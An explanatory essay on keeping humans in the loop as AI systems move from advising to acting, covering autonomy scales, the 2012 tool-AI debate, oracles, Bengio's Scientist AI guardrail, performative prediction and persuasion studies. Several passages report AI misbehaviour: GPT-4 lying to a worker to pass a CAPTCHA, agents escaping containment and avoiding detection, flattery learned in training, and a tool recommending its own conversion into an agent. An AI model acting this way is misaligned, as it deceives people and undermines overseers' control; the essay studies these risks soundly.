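# Keeping humans in the loop when AI systems advise and when they act

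## Advising, acting, and keeping a human in the loop

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can give a person information or a proposal and leave the rest to that person, or it can carry out a decision itself. In some intermediate arrangements, the system can act but must wait for someone's consent. These arrangements are commonly called "human in the loop". Companies, governments and researchers often propose this as a safeguard, though they mean several things by the term.

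A small company has received a supplier's invoice for €4,200. One clerk handles payments, and the company could buy any of four AI systems to help her. A flagging system compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, and marks it because the supplier charged for twelve boxes but delivered ten. A recommending system also proposes paying €3,500 now and querying the rest. The clerk then logs in to the bank and enters the payment herself, or decides not to. A click-to-pay system is connected to the company's bank account. It fills in the payment, shows it to the clerk, and sends the money when she presses a button. A pay-and-report system sends the money without her approval and lists the payment in the report she gets at five o'clock.

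The flagging and recommending systems are recommendation tools, which produce information or proposals that a person must act on for anything to happen. The pay-and-report system is an autonomous agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. The click-to-pay system fits neither description well because it can act, but not on its own.

The clerk is in the loop when nothing happens until she approves it, as with the button. She is also in the loop with a recommendation tool, simply because she makes the payments herself. She is on the loop when the system acts by itself while she watches and can stop it, and out of the loop when it acts and nobody is in a position to stop it. The pay-and-report system leaves her on the loop if payments wait in a queue overnight and she can cancel them. If the money leaves at noon and the report arrives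 at five, she is out of the loop, because even a careful reading comes too late to stop the payments.

### The older scales of automation

Engineers were grading such arrangements in the 1970s. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) wrote about underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls remotely. Fully autonomous robots were not available for this work, so the practical question was how much of it to give to a computer.

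Their answer included a scale of ten levels. In its usual summary, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 2 it lays out all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 up, it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

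Three of the invoice systems are easy to place. The recommending system is at level 4, click-to-pay is at level 5, and pay-and-report is at level 7, or level 6 if the bank holds payments overnight. Moving from level 5 to level 6 takes the clerk from in the loop to on the loop, which is a larger change than it looks. She can refuse a payment at both levels, but if she does nothing, it goes through only at level 6.

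A scale that grades help with choosing puts the flagging system at level 1, the same as having no computer, because the system offers no options, even though it has read and cross-checked every document in the file. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) solve this problem in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by splitting the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a system gets a separate rating for each function instead of a single grade. The flagging system is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, but not automated at all in choosing what to do or doing it.

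*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council panel's report, had already recommended roughly that profile. It called for highly automated gathering, combining and display of information, and for aids to help controllers decide how to keep aircraft apart. The panel also observed that automation of action has only two levels, manual and automated. This is hard to reconcile with a sliding scale for every function, but it fits the invoice example, where either the clerk or the software sends the money.

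On that reading, the clerk's button is part of choosing the payment rather than making it. The click-to-pay system makes the payment exactly as the pay-and-report system does, but the clerk still decides whether it goes out. Moving from advice to autonomy therefore takes two steps. The company must give the software the means to pay, which requires a bank connection and credentials, and give up the final decision, which may require only a change of setting.

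### Scales for AI agents

Interest in grading returned with AI agents, which today are mostly programs that let a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) operate tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Calling a product an "agent" does not establish what role a person has in its operation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, which departs from the historical meaning of the term.

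*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role that remains for the user. In one example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes, while the request, model, tools and computer stay the same.

- **Operator (L1).** The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, or summarises a report when she asks.
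- **Collaborator (L2).** User and agent split a plan between them and work in parallel, and she can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent plans and leads. The user comments and requests changes but may have no way to take the controls.
- **Approver (L4).** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or when a consequential step needs her signature.
- **Observer (L5).** The agent delivers a finished report. The user has had a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

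The flagging and recommending systems belong at L1. Pay-and-report is at L5, provided that the clerk can only read the log or shut the whole system down; if she can cancel single payments, she has more control than an observer. Click-to-pay is harder to place because its level depends on how much the software does unasked before the button appears. An L1 agent may propose actions but execute none before the user approves, so software that only proposes a payment and waits for the clerk to click fits L1. An agent that follows up with the supplier about missing papers, corrects the ledger, schedules the month's payments and stops only for the clerk to approve each transfer is at L4, even though she sees the same button.

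*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides the range at different points. Its levels run from A0, where a system only observes, to A4, where it acts and delegates to subordinate systems. At A1 a system may analyse and recommend but cannot cause a consequential effect. At A2 it may act after the required approval, and at A3 it acts alone within set limits. This separates the recommending system from click-to-pay, which L1 can group together. The separation is better for examining what happens when approval fails, because only the A2 system has the means to pay. However, the definition of A2 allows "equivalent external confirmation" in place of human approval, so an A2 system need not have a person in the loop.

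Applied to the invoice, the scales give these results:

| Invoice system | Who has the last word | Who sends the money | Ten-level scale of 1978 | User's role | A0 to A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Clerk | Clerk | 1 | Operator (L1) | A1 |
| Recommends | Clerk | Clerk | 4 | Operator (L1) | A1 |
| Pays after a click | Clerk | Software | 5 | Operator (L1) or approver (L4) | A2 |
| Pays and reports | Software | Software | 7 | Observer (L5) | A3 |

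Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designed the agent to run without its user. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it grows with the tools the agent can use. A program that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy but little agency. In the invoice case, connecting the bank account raises the software's agency, and removing the button raises its autonomy.

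Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision and does not follow automatically from capability. The invoice example gives this some support, since the same model could be used in all four systems. *Defining AI Agents* summarises a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, who tie autonomy more closely to capability and expect higher levels of it as systems progress towards general intelligence. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a more capable model makes the higher levels usable, but somebody still has to choose one. The design view leaves open how free that choice is once buyers start comparing products.

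The autonomy level of a finished product is also hard to measure. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks with no user, then adding approvals, then consultation, and so on, until the agent passes a fixed threshold. The least involvement that suffices gives the level. But the result also depends on the agent's competence. An agent that pays the wrong invoices without asking anyone would fail the unassisted round, and the test would move on to lower levels, although nobody is supervising the agent.

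Organisations have begun to use the scale anyway. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles for rating the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. That is a sensible default, but Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that can generate revenue once a user gives a simple approval has similar risks to an L5 agent that does so unaided. An agent's level doesn't measure how hard that approval is to get.

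### Where "human in the loop" comes from

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the loose use of "human in the loop" to three fields that gave the person different jobs. In aviation the person is there to prevent unintended harm. An autopilot holds its course without the pilot's approval, while the pilot watches the instruments and takes over if something goes wrong. By the definitions above, this puts the pilot on the loop. In the debate over autonomous weapons the person authorises a consequential act, which is the strict sense of the phrase. In machine learning the person labels data or corrects outputs, and developers use those corrections to train the model further.

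The machine-learning sense of "human in the loop" is the most likely to mislead. Suppose the clerk marks the mistakes in her five o'clock report and the developer trains the next version on her marks. The seller of the pay-and-report system could then truthfully claim to have a human in the loop, even though no payment ever waited for her approval.

Other sources define the term differently. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a short essay on supervising autonomous systems, defines human in the loop as a system that does what a human tells it to. Under that definition, the person gives the instruction, whereas with the button she only decides whether to accept one that the software wrote. The essay also describes a model in which the system consults a person on a very small fraction of its actions and otherwise does what it predicts she would have said. Under that model, her judgment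 would shape every payment, though she would see very few of them.

Industry usage is also inconsistent. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, found technology companies using the phrase for people who prompt an AI assistant, people who take over at key moments, and people who check the final work. Its example of a takeover was Operator, an OpenAI agent for online errands, which handed control to the user for login and payment details. Goldman Sachs described human "checkers" for sensitive workflows. Checking finished work is a strong safeguard for a draft contract, but it comes too late for a bank transfer unless someone can reverse the transfer.

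Mitchell and colleagues argue that with AI agents these jobs now fall to a single user, who must prevent harm, authorise actions and supply training data through her clicks. Giving her these jobs does not guarantee that she does any of them well. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence at hand shows it is wrong, is one of several reasons a clerk may approve a bad invoice.

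Three questions follow from the clerk's position. The first is what separates advice from action, since a clerk who always follows the system's recommendations moves as much money as an agent would. The second is who gains when the company takes her out of the process, and whether the same people bear the loss when a transfer goes wrong. The third is whether a firm can stay in business selling only advisory systems, which its developers restrict to giving advice, leaving every outside action to people. Some researchers want more AI built that way, but such a firm has to compete with rivals that offer to pay the invoices too.

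## The case for AI that only gives advice

Most of the people who have argued for advisory-only AI feared that a system more capable than its makers would pursue a badly chosen goal and that nobody would be able to stop it. Each of them proposes leaving something out of the system, but they disagree about what to leave out.

### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Donors kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a small charity working on the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute hoped to give such a system a "Friendly" goal, one reasonably in harmony with what humans want. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can learn from trying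 them out. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer option, AI that only gives advice, which was also the normal way to write software.

His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on distance, likely traffic and similar factors, then displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he can ignore it or change the settings. Google Maps plans routes far better than he does, but it isn't trying to get him to drive anywhere, so he has no reason to suspect a trick.

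Under Karnofsky's definition, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P, given a set of data, D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. In the invoice case, D is the order, the delivery note and the invoice. The recommending system and the pay-and-report system could run the same code until one displays a payment of €3,500 and the other sends it.

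Karnofsky proposed removing only the step in which an AI system carries out its plan. He expected this to let people inspect a plan before anything happened, and to let developers find faults by experiment instead of having to prove in advance that a system was safe. He believed that programmers could separate scoring options from acting on them in most or all modern software, but he was less confident that intelligence in general divides so neatly.

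One objection was that a tool may need more data to score its options, and collecting data is an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what to collect. Developers could later let it skip particular steps of human review, once they had seen those steps work as intended. Others told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He thought this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, since anyone in such a hurry would also ignore a theory of Friendliness.

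### Oracles and services

An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined how people might control one in *Thinking inside the box*, and found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a system. The restriction limits the oracle's output, but the oracle may still have goals of its own, which is why LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry that summarises the paper, covers physical isolation, the danger that the oracle manipulates the people it talks to, which questions are safe to ask, and "utility indifference", a way of designing a system so that it has nothing to gain from a chosen event. Karnofsky complained that discussions of oracles described an agent trapped in a box, whereas his tool had no wants to contain.

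Nick Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared oracles with genies, which carry out one command and wait for the next; sovereigns, which pursue broad aims without further instruction; and tools. He thought even an oracle that nobody trusts could be useful, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. He was more doubtful about tools, because a program that searches widely enough for a solution may find one its designers never intended, and a program that has to plan its own search may start to behave like an agent.

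Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions whether anyone needs a single general machine. Drexler describes a large collection of AI services, each built for a bounded task such as translating a text or testing a design. Together they could do whatever a general agent could do, including developing new services, without a unified agent that has long-term goals of its own. A service may still act within its task, so his proposal is less strict than an advisory-only design. In the small company, one service might match the documents, another propose the payment, and a third send it.

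### How Scientist AI should work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on the actions open to a system, how strongly it pursues goals, and its intelligence. Karnofsky's tool does without the actions, while the paper's "Scientist AI" would do without the pursuit of goals but keep the intelligence.

Their reason is that a system can acquire goals that nobody gave it. Training on human text teaches a model to imitate people, possibly including their drive to preserve themselves. Further training rewards answers that human raters like, which can encourage flattery or deceit. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads the work, has since described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment, tried to avoid detection and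 launched cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. An adviser with its own goals could choose its advice to bring about the outcome it favoured, even if it were disconnected from the bank.

In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a three-stage process.

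In the first stage, software turns documents into statements that are either true or false, most of which record that somebody said something. It uses plain factual wording only for direct measurements, completed computations, proofs, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. The supplier's invoice would enter the data as "the supplier claimed to have delivered twelve boxes", with a date and a source, rather than as "the supplier delivered twelve boxes". The number of boxes would remain an open question. The system is meant to learn from boasts, lies and expressions of desire by explaining them, without adopting them.

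The second stage trains the predictor. Training starts with a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before any data come in, and revises these probabilities using the data to give the Bayesian posterior. Calculating the posterior exactly is usually infeasible, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, the network estimates the probability that *y* is true. It can answer immediately, or a second component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements for the network to rate and combine. The clerk might learn that there is a 90% chance that two boxes are missing, and see the statements that support this estimate.

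During training, developers must not reward, penalise or select any version of the predictor for what happened after people used its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Suppose a company trained an ordinary assistant on subscription renewals, and clerks renewed more often when its answers accused suppliers of cheating. Training would favour accusations, whether or not they were true. The predictor learns only from a fixed dataset, so it gets no reward for renewals. It can still forecast the effects of its own answers, and later events can enter a future version's data as ordinary observations.

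In the third stage, separate code that people can audit sends questions to the predictor and screens the answers. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a set limit.

The same check could be applied to someone else's agent. If the pay-and-report system proposed to send €4,200, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the code would block the payment if the risk was too high. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Every payment that passes the check would go out without the clerk seeing it. An AI that only predicts would thus help companies deploy AI that acts.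 Bengio and colleagues list this among its three main uses, alongside helping human scientists and helping researchers build more capable AI safely.

### What LawZero has published

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. Its main theoretical result so far is the 2026 paper's limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if it would still make a specified harm too likely with the safety check in place. In simplified notation:

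probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all the predictors that could exist before training are grouped by how far each falls short of the honest target. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity in a working system.

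Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality under stated conditions, but they argue, rather than prove, that both factors are small. To cause serious harm that is hard to bring about, they reason, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few random networks would do that, so *R* should be tiny, and training doesn't directly reward it, so *C* should be modest. This is a plausible reason to expect little deception that looks deliberate, but it gives much less assurance against a single bad answer that does great damage by itself.

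The paper also does not cover misuse, malicious prompts, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It sets requirements for the stage that sorts claims from facts but gives no finished method for meeting them. This is a large gap because the rest of the design depends on that stage.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. It also lists agentic extensions as a current research direction. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* (2026) reports C$150 million in funding for the project from Canada and a promised €100 million from Germany. The case for Scientist AI will remain mostly theoretical until LawZero demonstrates its first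 working products, which it plans to do in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

### The argument behind the proposals

These proposals differ in their engineering, but the case for advisory-only AI that runs through them depends on four premises:

1. An AI system can do serious harm only through actions in the world.
2. A person stands before every such action and can refuse it.
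3. That person can tell good advice from bad.
4. Most of the benefit of AI survives the restriction.

The first three are supposed to make the system safe, and the last makes it worth building. No author defends all of them equally well.

Bengio and colleagues give the clearest reason to think that harm requires action. They compare a system with no available actions to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot move and so cannot affect the world. But they weaken this point by noting that even a system confined to one computer can influence the people who operate it. If advice can work as an action in this way, removing the system's ability to act directly is not enough, so they want to remove its goals too.

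Karnofsky gives the most support to the premise that a person approves every action before it happens, since he defines a tool that way. But he was willing to drop review steps once they had a good record, at least for collecting data. An AI guardrail replaces the person altogether. Both changes may be sensible, but a developer who makes them can no longer cite human approval as the reason the system is safe.

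Karnofsky and Bengio defend different parts of the claim about telling good advice from bad. Karnofsky wants the tool to show its reasoning so that users can spot errors, while Bengio wants to remove any motive for deception so that any remaining errors are unintentional. Scientist AI would give the clerk a stronger reason to trust the figure on her screen, but if she failed to notice an overestimate of the payment, it would cost the company just as much whether it was unintentional or deliberate.

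Drexler has the best answer on benefits, because a large enough collection of services could cover almost any task, though partly because he allows services to act. Bengio and colleagues make a narrower case for science, arguing that a system can generate hypotheses and design experiments without pursuing goals. Such a system suits research, where the aim is knowledge, but it helps less with tasks that require action, such as paying invoices.

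### Yudkowsky's reply

Within weeks, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that displaying a plan does not make it safe if nobody can check it. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue displays a warning that a player must move a pawn or lose the game. The full explanation is a tree of billions of possible positions. Or suppose an AI outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, and no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. The user must either trust the answer without checking it or not use it.

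Yudkowsky thought that the obvious fix, requiring plans that people can understand, would create a new problem because the program would then have to choose its explanations by their effect on the reader. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program tells him that he will almost certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost, so the program scores perfectly on the question as written. Yudkowsky called telling an AI only to make suggestions "just more English", meaning that it sounded safe because nobody had yet turned it into mathematics.

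He also denied that software normally works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking anyone, because getting human advice usually takes too much effort or adds too little. The writer Gwern Branwen later developed this into an economic objection to tool AI.

Karnofsky answered in the comments with a procedure. The program computes a plan and prints it using a fixed routine that does not choose words for their effect on the reader. People question the program about the plan's consequences and adjust the program until the plan looks safe. They then carry out the plan by other means. They consider automating more of the process only after repeating it many times. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful system might represent the world in terms that no human could read. He added that the system would have to know what people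 care about before it could tell them which effects mattered. Otherwise, it might propose a plan to free up computer storage that would erase everyone's music, and not list this as an effect.

Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps does not think as he does either, and that he could not understand a printout of its calculations, but the map still lets him judge the route. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted anyone could easily say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that the people who built it had good ways of finding out. Yudkowsky did not think readable systems were impossible, and his own plans required parts of an AI to stay understandable to its programmers. He expected this to be very difficult, possibly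 30% of the total difficulty.

The best answer to Yudkowsky is that people can often check a plan without understanding how the machine found it. In one of his own examples, mathematicians and programmers needed about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, but anyone can check a 20-move solution by turning the cube. Similarly, a laboratory can make a little of the protein and see how it folds, and the clerk can count the boxes. When a test is easy and reversible, showing a person the plan gives her real control, even if she could never have produced the plan herself.

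The answer fails when the only way to test the advice is to carry out the whole plan, as with a reform of a country's banking system. The person can still refuse, but then loses whatever the advice was worth. Two of the premises therefore conflict. A user is safer if she acts only on advice she can check, but to get the full benefit of a machine that knows more than she does, she has to act on everything it recommends, which leaves her little control. How well advisory-only AI works depends on how much valuable advice is easy to check, and in 2012 neither man had evidence on that.

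Early large language models didn't closely match what either man had pictured. They were far more general than the specialised tools Karnofsky had in mind, but they did little until somebody typed a request. Developers then connected them to other software and turned them into agents.

Karnofsky has partly changed his view. In 2012 he expected advanced AI to resemble Google Maps and have no wants, though he allowed during the exchange that very advanced AI might need methods unlike those of normal software. He later made the risks of advanced AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he led. In a 2022 essay, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, he argued that training by trial and error could leave powerful systems with aims that their developers never intended. He changed his mind about what developers will build by default, and a person could agree with him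 and still think that a system which displays its plans is safer than one which executes them.

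## Whether advice can be separated from action

Under Karnofsky's definition, an agent differs from a tool only in carrying out the plan. That step is easy to identify in the invoice example, but harder when somebody automates the clerk's part, when a system has to act to produce its advice, or when the advice changes the thing it is about.

### A short program around a chatbot

A programmer can make an autonomous agent out of a chatbot that seems to be only a recommendation tool, without changing the model inside it. The chatbot can only write text, but the programmer can add a short loop that gives it a goal, prompts it for the next command, runs that command on a computer, pastes the result into the conversation and prompts it again.

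By the spring of 2023, hobbyists were using language models to carry out tasks as well as advise on them. AutoGPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March that year, took a goal in ordinary language and used models such as GPT-4 to break it into smaller tasks. It then worked through them with a web browser and access to files. People tried it on software development and market research, and somebody gave one version, ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity.

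Whether a system is advisory depends on both the model and how it is deployed. A seller can leave a bank connection out of a system that makes recommendations, but a customer with a competent programmer can add one, so the system stays advisory only as long as somebody prevents that.

### A report that takes an hour

Suppose the clerk asks an AI research assistant whether the supplier is reliable. The assistant browses for an hour and returns a two-page report, which she is free to ignore. But if it can also send e-mail, it may have asked the supplier's other customers about missing boxes. Ignoring the report won't take back those e-mails, and the supplier may soon hear that the company has doubts.

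Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mention a more worrying example in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and it found a human worker to solve it. It told the worker that it was not a robot and that it had a vision impairment. Getting past a CAPTCHA can be a routine step in collecting information, but here it meant deceiving somebody.

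Parasuraman and colleagues rate automation separately for four functions, which helps a little because gathering information and taking action are two of them. The distinction helps less when gathering information itself affects other people. An assistant that searches a stored copy of the web comes close to giving pure advice. One that logs in to sites, fills in forms or writes to strangers is acting while it gathers information, even if it delivers only a report. A buyer has to ask who approves those steps as well as who acts on the report.

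### Directions for a thousand drivers

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a safe tool, and it fits that model when it advises a single driver. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) considers a crowd leaving a concert when the navigation system predicts that a small country road will be fastest. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and the small road takes 15 minutes when empty plus one minute for every 20 cars. If the system forecasts 15 minutes for the small road and 1,000 drivers take it, the trip takes 65 minutes. If the system then forecasts 65 minutes the next night, everyone stays on the main road and the small road is empty. A forecast of 30 minutes can come true if 300 drivers take the small road.

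Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of forecast its name in machine learning. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Here, releasing a model with settings θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ), and the performative risk is the model's average error on those data:

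PR(θ) = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its release produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models, with each judged on the data its own release would produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions, including that the data do not change too much when the model changes.

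They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but their formulas also apply to students taking an exam. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that a pessimistic forecast may discourage students from studying. Suppose that when students hear a forecast of 50%, strong students pass 70% of the time and weak students 30%. Suppose also that for every ten points the forecast rises or falls from there, the true chance of passing rises or falls by two points.

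| Forecasting model | Strong students hear | Strong students pass | Weak students hear | Weak students pass | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 70% | 74% | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates its forecasts. This makes each forecast less accurate, but it also pushes the results further from even odds, which makes them easier to predict, and the second effect is larger. If developers selected models by their error on outcomes that the models had influenced, they would end up with one that discourages weak students, even though they had given it no goal except accuracy and it could act only by reporting a number. Consequence-invariance, the training rule that Bengio and colleagues propose, is meant to exclude this kind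 of selection.

Ordinary retraining leads instead to the stable model, which is milder but still lowers the weak students' chances. Stability is not always a sign of quality, since *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives cases in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly shows that a predictor can have the worst performative risk in its class and still pass demanding tests of calibration, the property that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. An audit that compares forecasts with results could therefore miss the damage.

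Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome to estimate how navigation services affect traffic. They took trips from GPS data and routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, then varied the share of cars following the recommended routes from 0 to 100%. In heavy traffic, when every car followed the recommendations, the number of road segments in use fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome. Google Maps and TomTom's services cut carbon dioxide emissions by 19–22% in Milan, whereas Bing Maps raised them by about 9% in Rome once enough drivers used it. The routes were based on typical traffic rather than live conditions, so the simulated services could not send drivers elsewhere as a jam formed, and the real effect may be smaller.

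One remedy, proposed in *Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System* (2024), is to feed the recommended routes back into the traffic prediction and reroute cars away from congested areas. This could shorten everyone's journey, but the system would then be managing the city's traffic through its drivers. Each driver could still ignore the directions and lose a few minutes, but the people who live on the small road would have no such choice about the cars passing their houses.

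### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, who had studied oracles with Sandberg and Bostrom, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough adviser would recommend its own conversion. His argument has four steps:

1. Somebody asks a tool for the best realistic plan to reach a goal, using only the resources that person controls.
2. The best plan is the one that uses those resources most effectively.
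3. The tool is itself one of the resources, and an unusually effective one.
4. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it.

The conversion need not be explicit in the plan. Armstrong suggests that it could be a side effect of something complicated, or that the plan could have people copy the software into an agent. The plan could also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. In the small company, somebody might ask the recommending system how to stop paying suppliers late, and an honest and sensible answer would be to give the system the bank credentials.

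Some readers objected that a tool does nothing by default, so a tool told to find a plan and stop will do so. Armstrong replied that the plan it suggests before stopping could still be to build an agent. Another reader thought that the tool would first need to model its own workings and how they might change. Google Maps has no such model, and the options it compares don't include giving itself control of the car.

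A more serious objection is that a system is already planning as an agent would if it surveys everything a company owns, counts itself among the assets and compares futures in which it has different powers. On this view, Armstrong has described an agent that lacks the means to act, and has not shown that ordinary tools tend to become agents. For example, a program that only chooses an amount between zero and €4,200 cannot recommend that anyone give it credentials.

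The objection works against the word "want" in Armstrong's title and against applying the argument to narrow software. It is weaker for general-purpose assistants, because people ask them open-ended questions and they could suggest automation just because it is common business advice. Armstrong conceded that he had a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalised. One of his readers asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". A series of reasonable recommendations that somebody accepts would be enough for this to happen, even without any scheming by the software.

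### Advice chosen for its effect on the listener

Armstrong's version in which people always follow the tool's advice would require a very persuasive tool. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive current systems are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system whose task was to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

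The AI systems moved opinion about 13 points further than the control chat did. Ordinary online workers moved it 4.7 points further, professional canvassers 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3, although they had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7. None of the individual estimates for human persuaders exceeded the AI average.

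The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached group disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner gave them false information.

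In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

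The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade. The experiments therefore show what such models can do on request, not that an ordinary assistant does it unasked. But a company could get a similar result without telling a model to persuade. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that an AI system can draft many replies and select the most persuasive, much as a politician might choose among speechwriters' drafts. Suppose the seller of the recommending system tries twenty wordings and keeps the one clerks accept most often. Every payment still needs the clerk's approval, but that approval is weaker evidence that the payment is right, because the seller chose the wording to obtain it.

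### Whether competence brings goals

In these examples somebody asked for persuasion or rewarded it, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to get goal-directed systems without trying to. *Resources for Chapter 3*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. "Want" here describes behaviour, not feelings. A system wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change.

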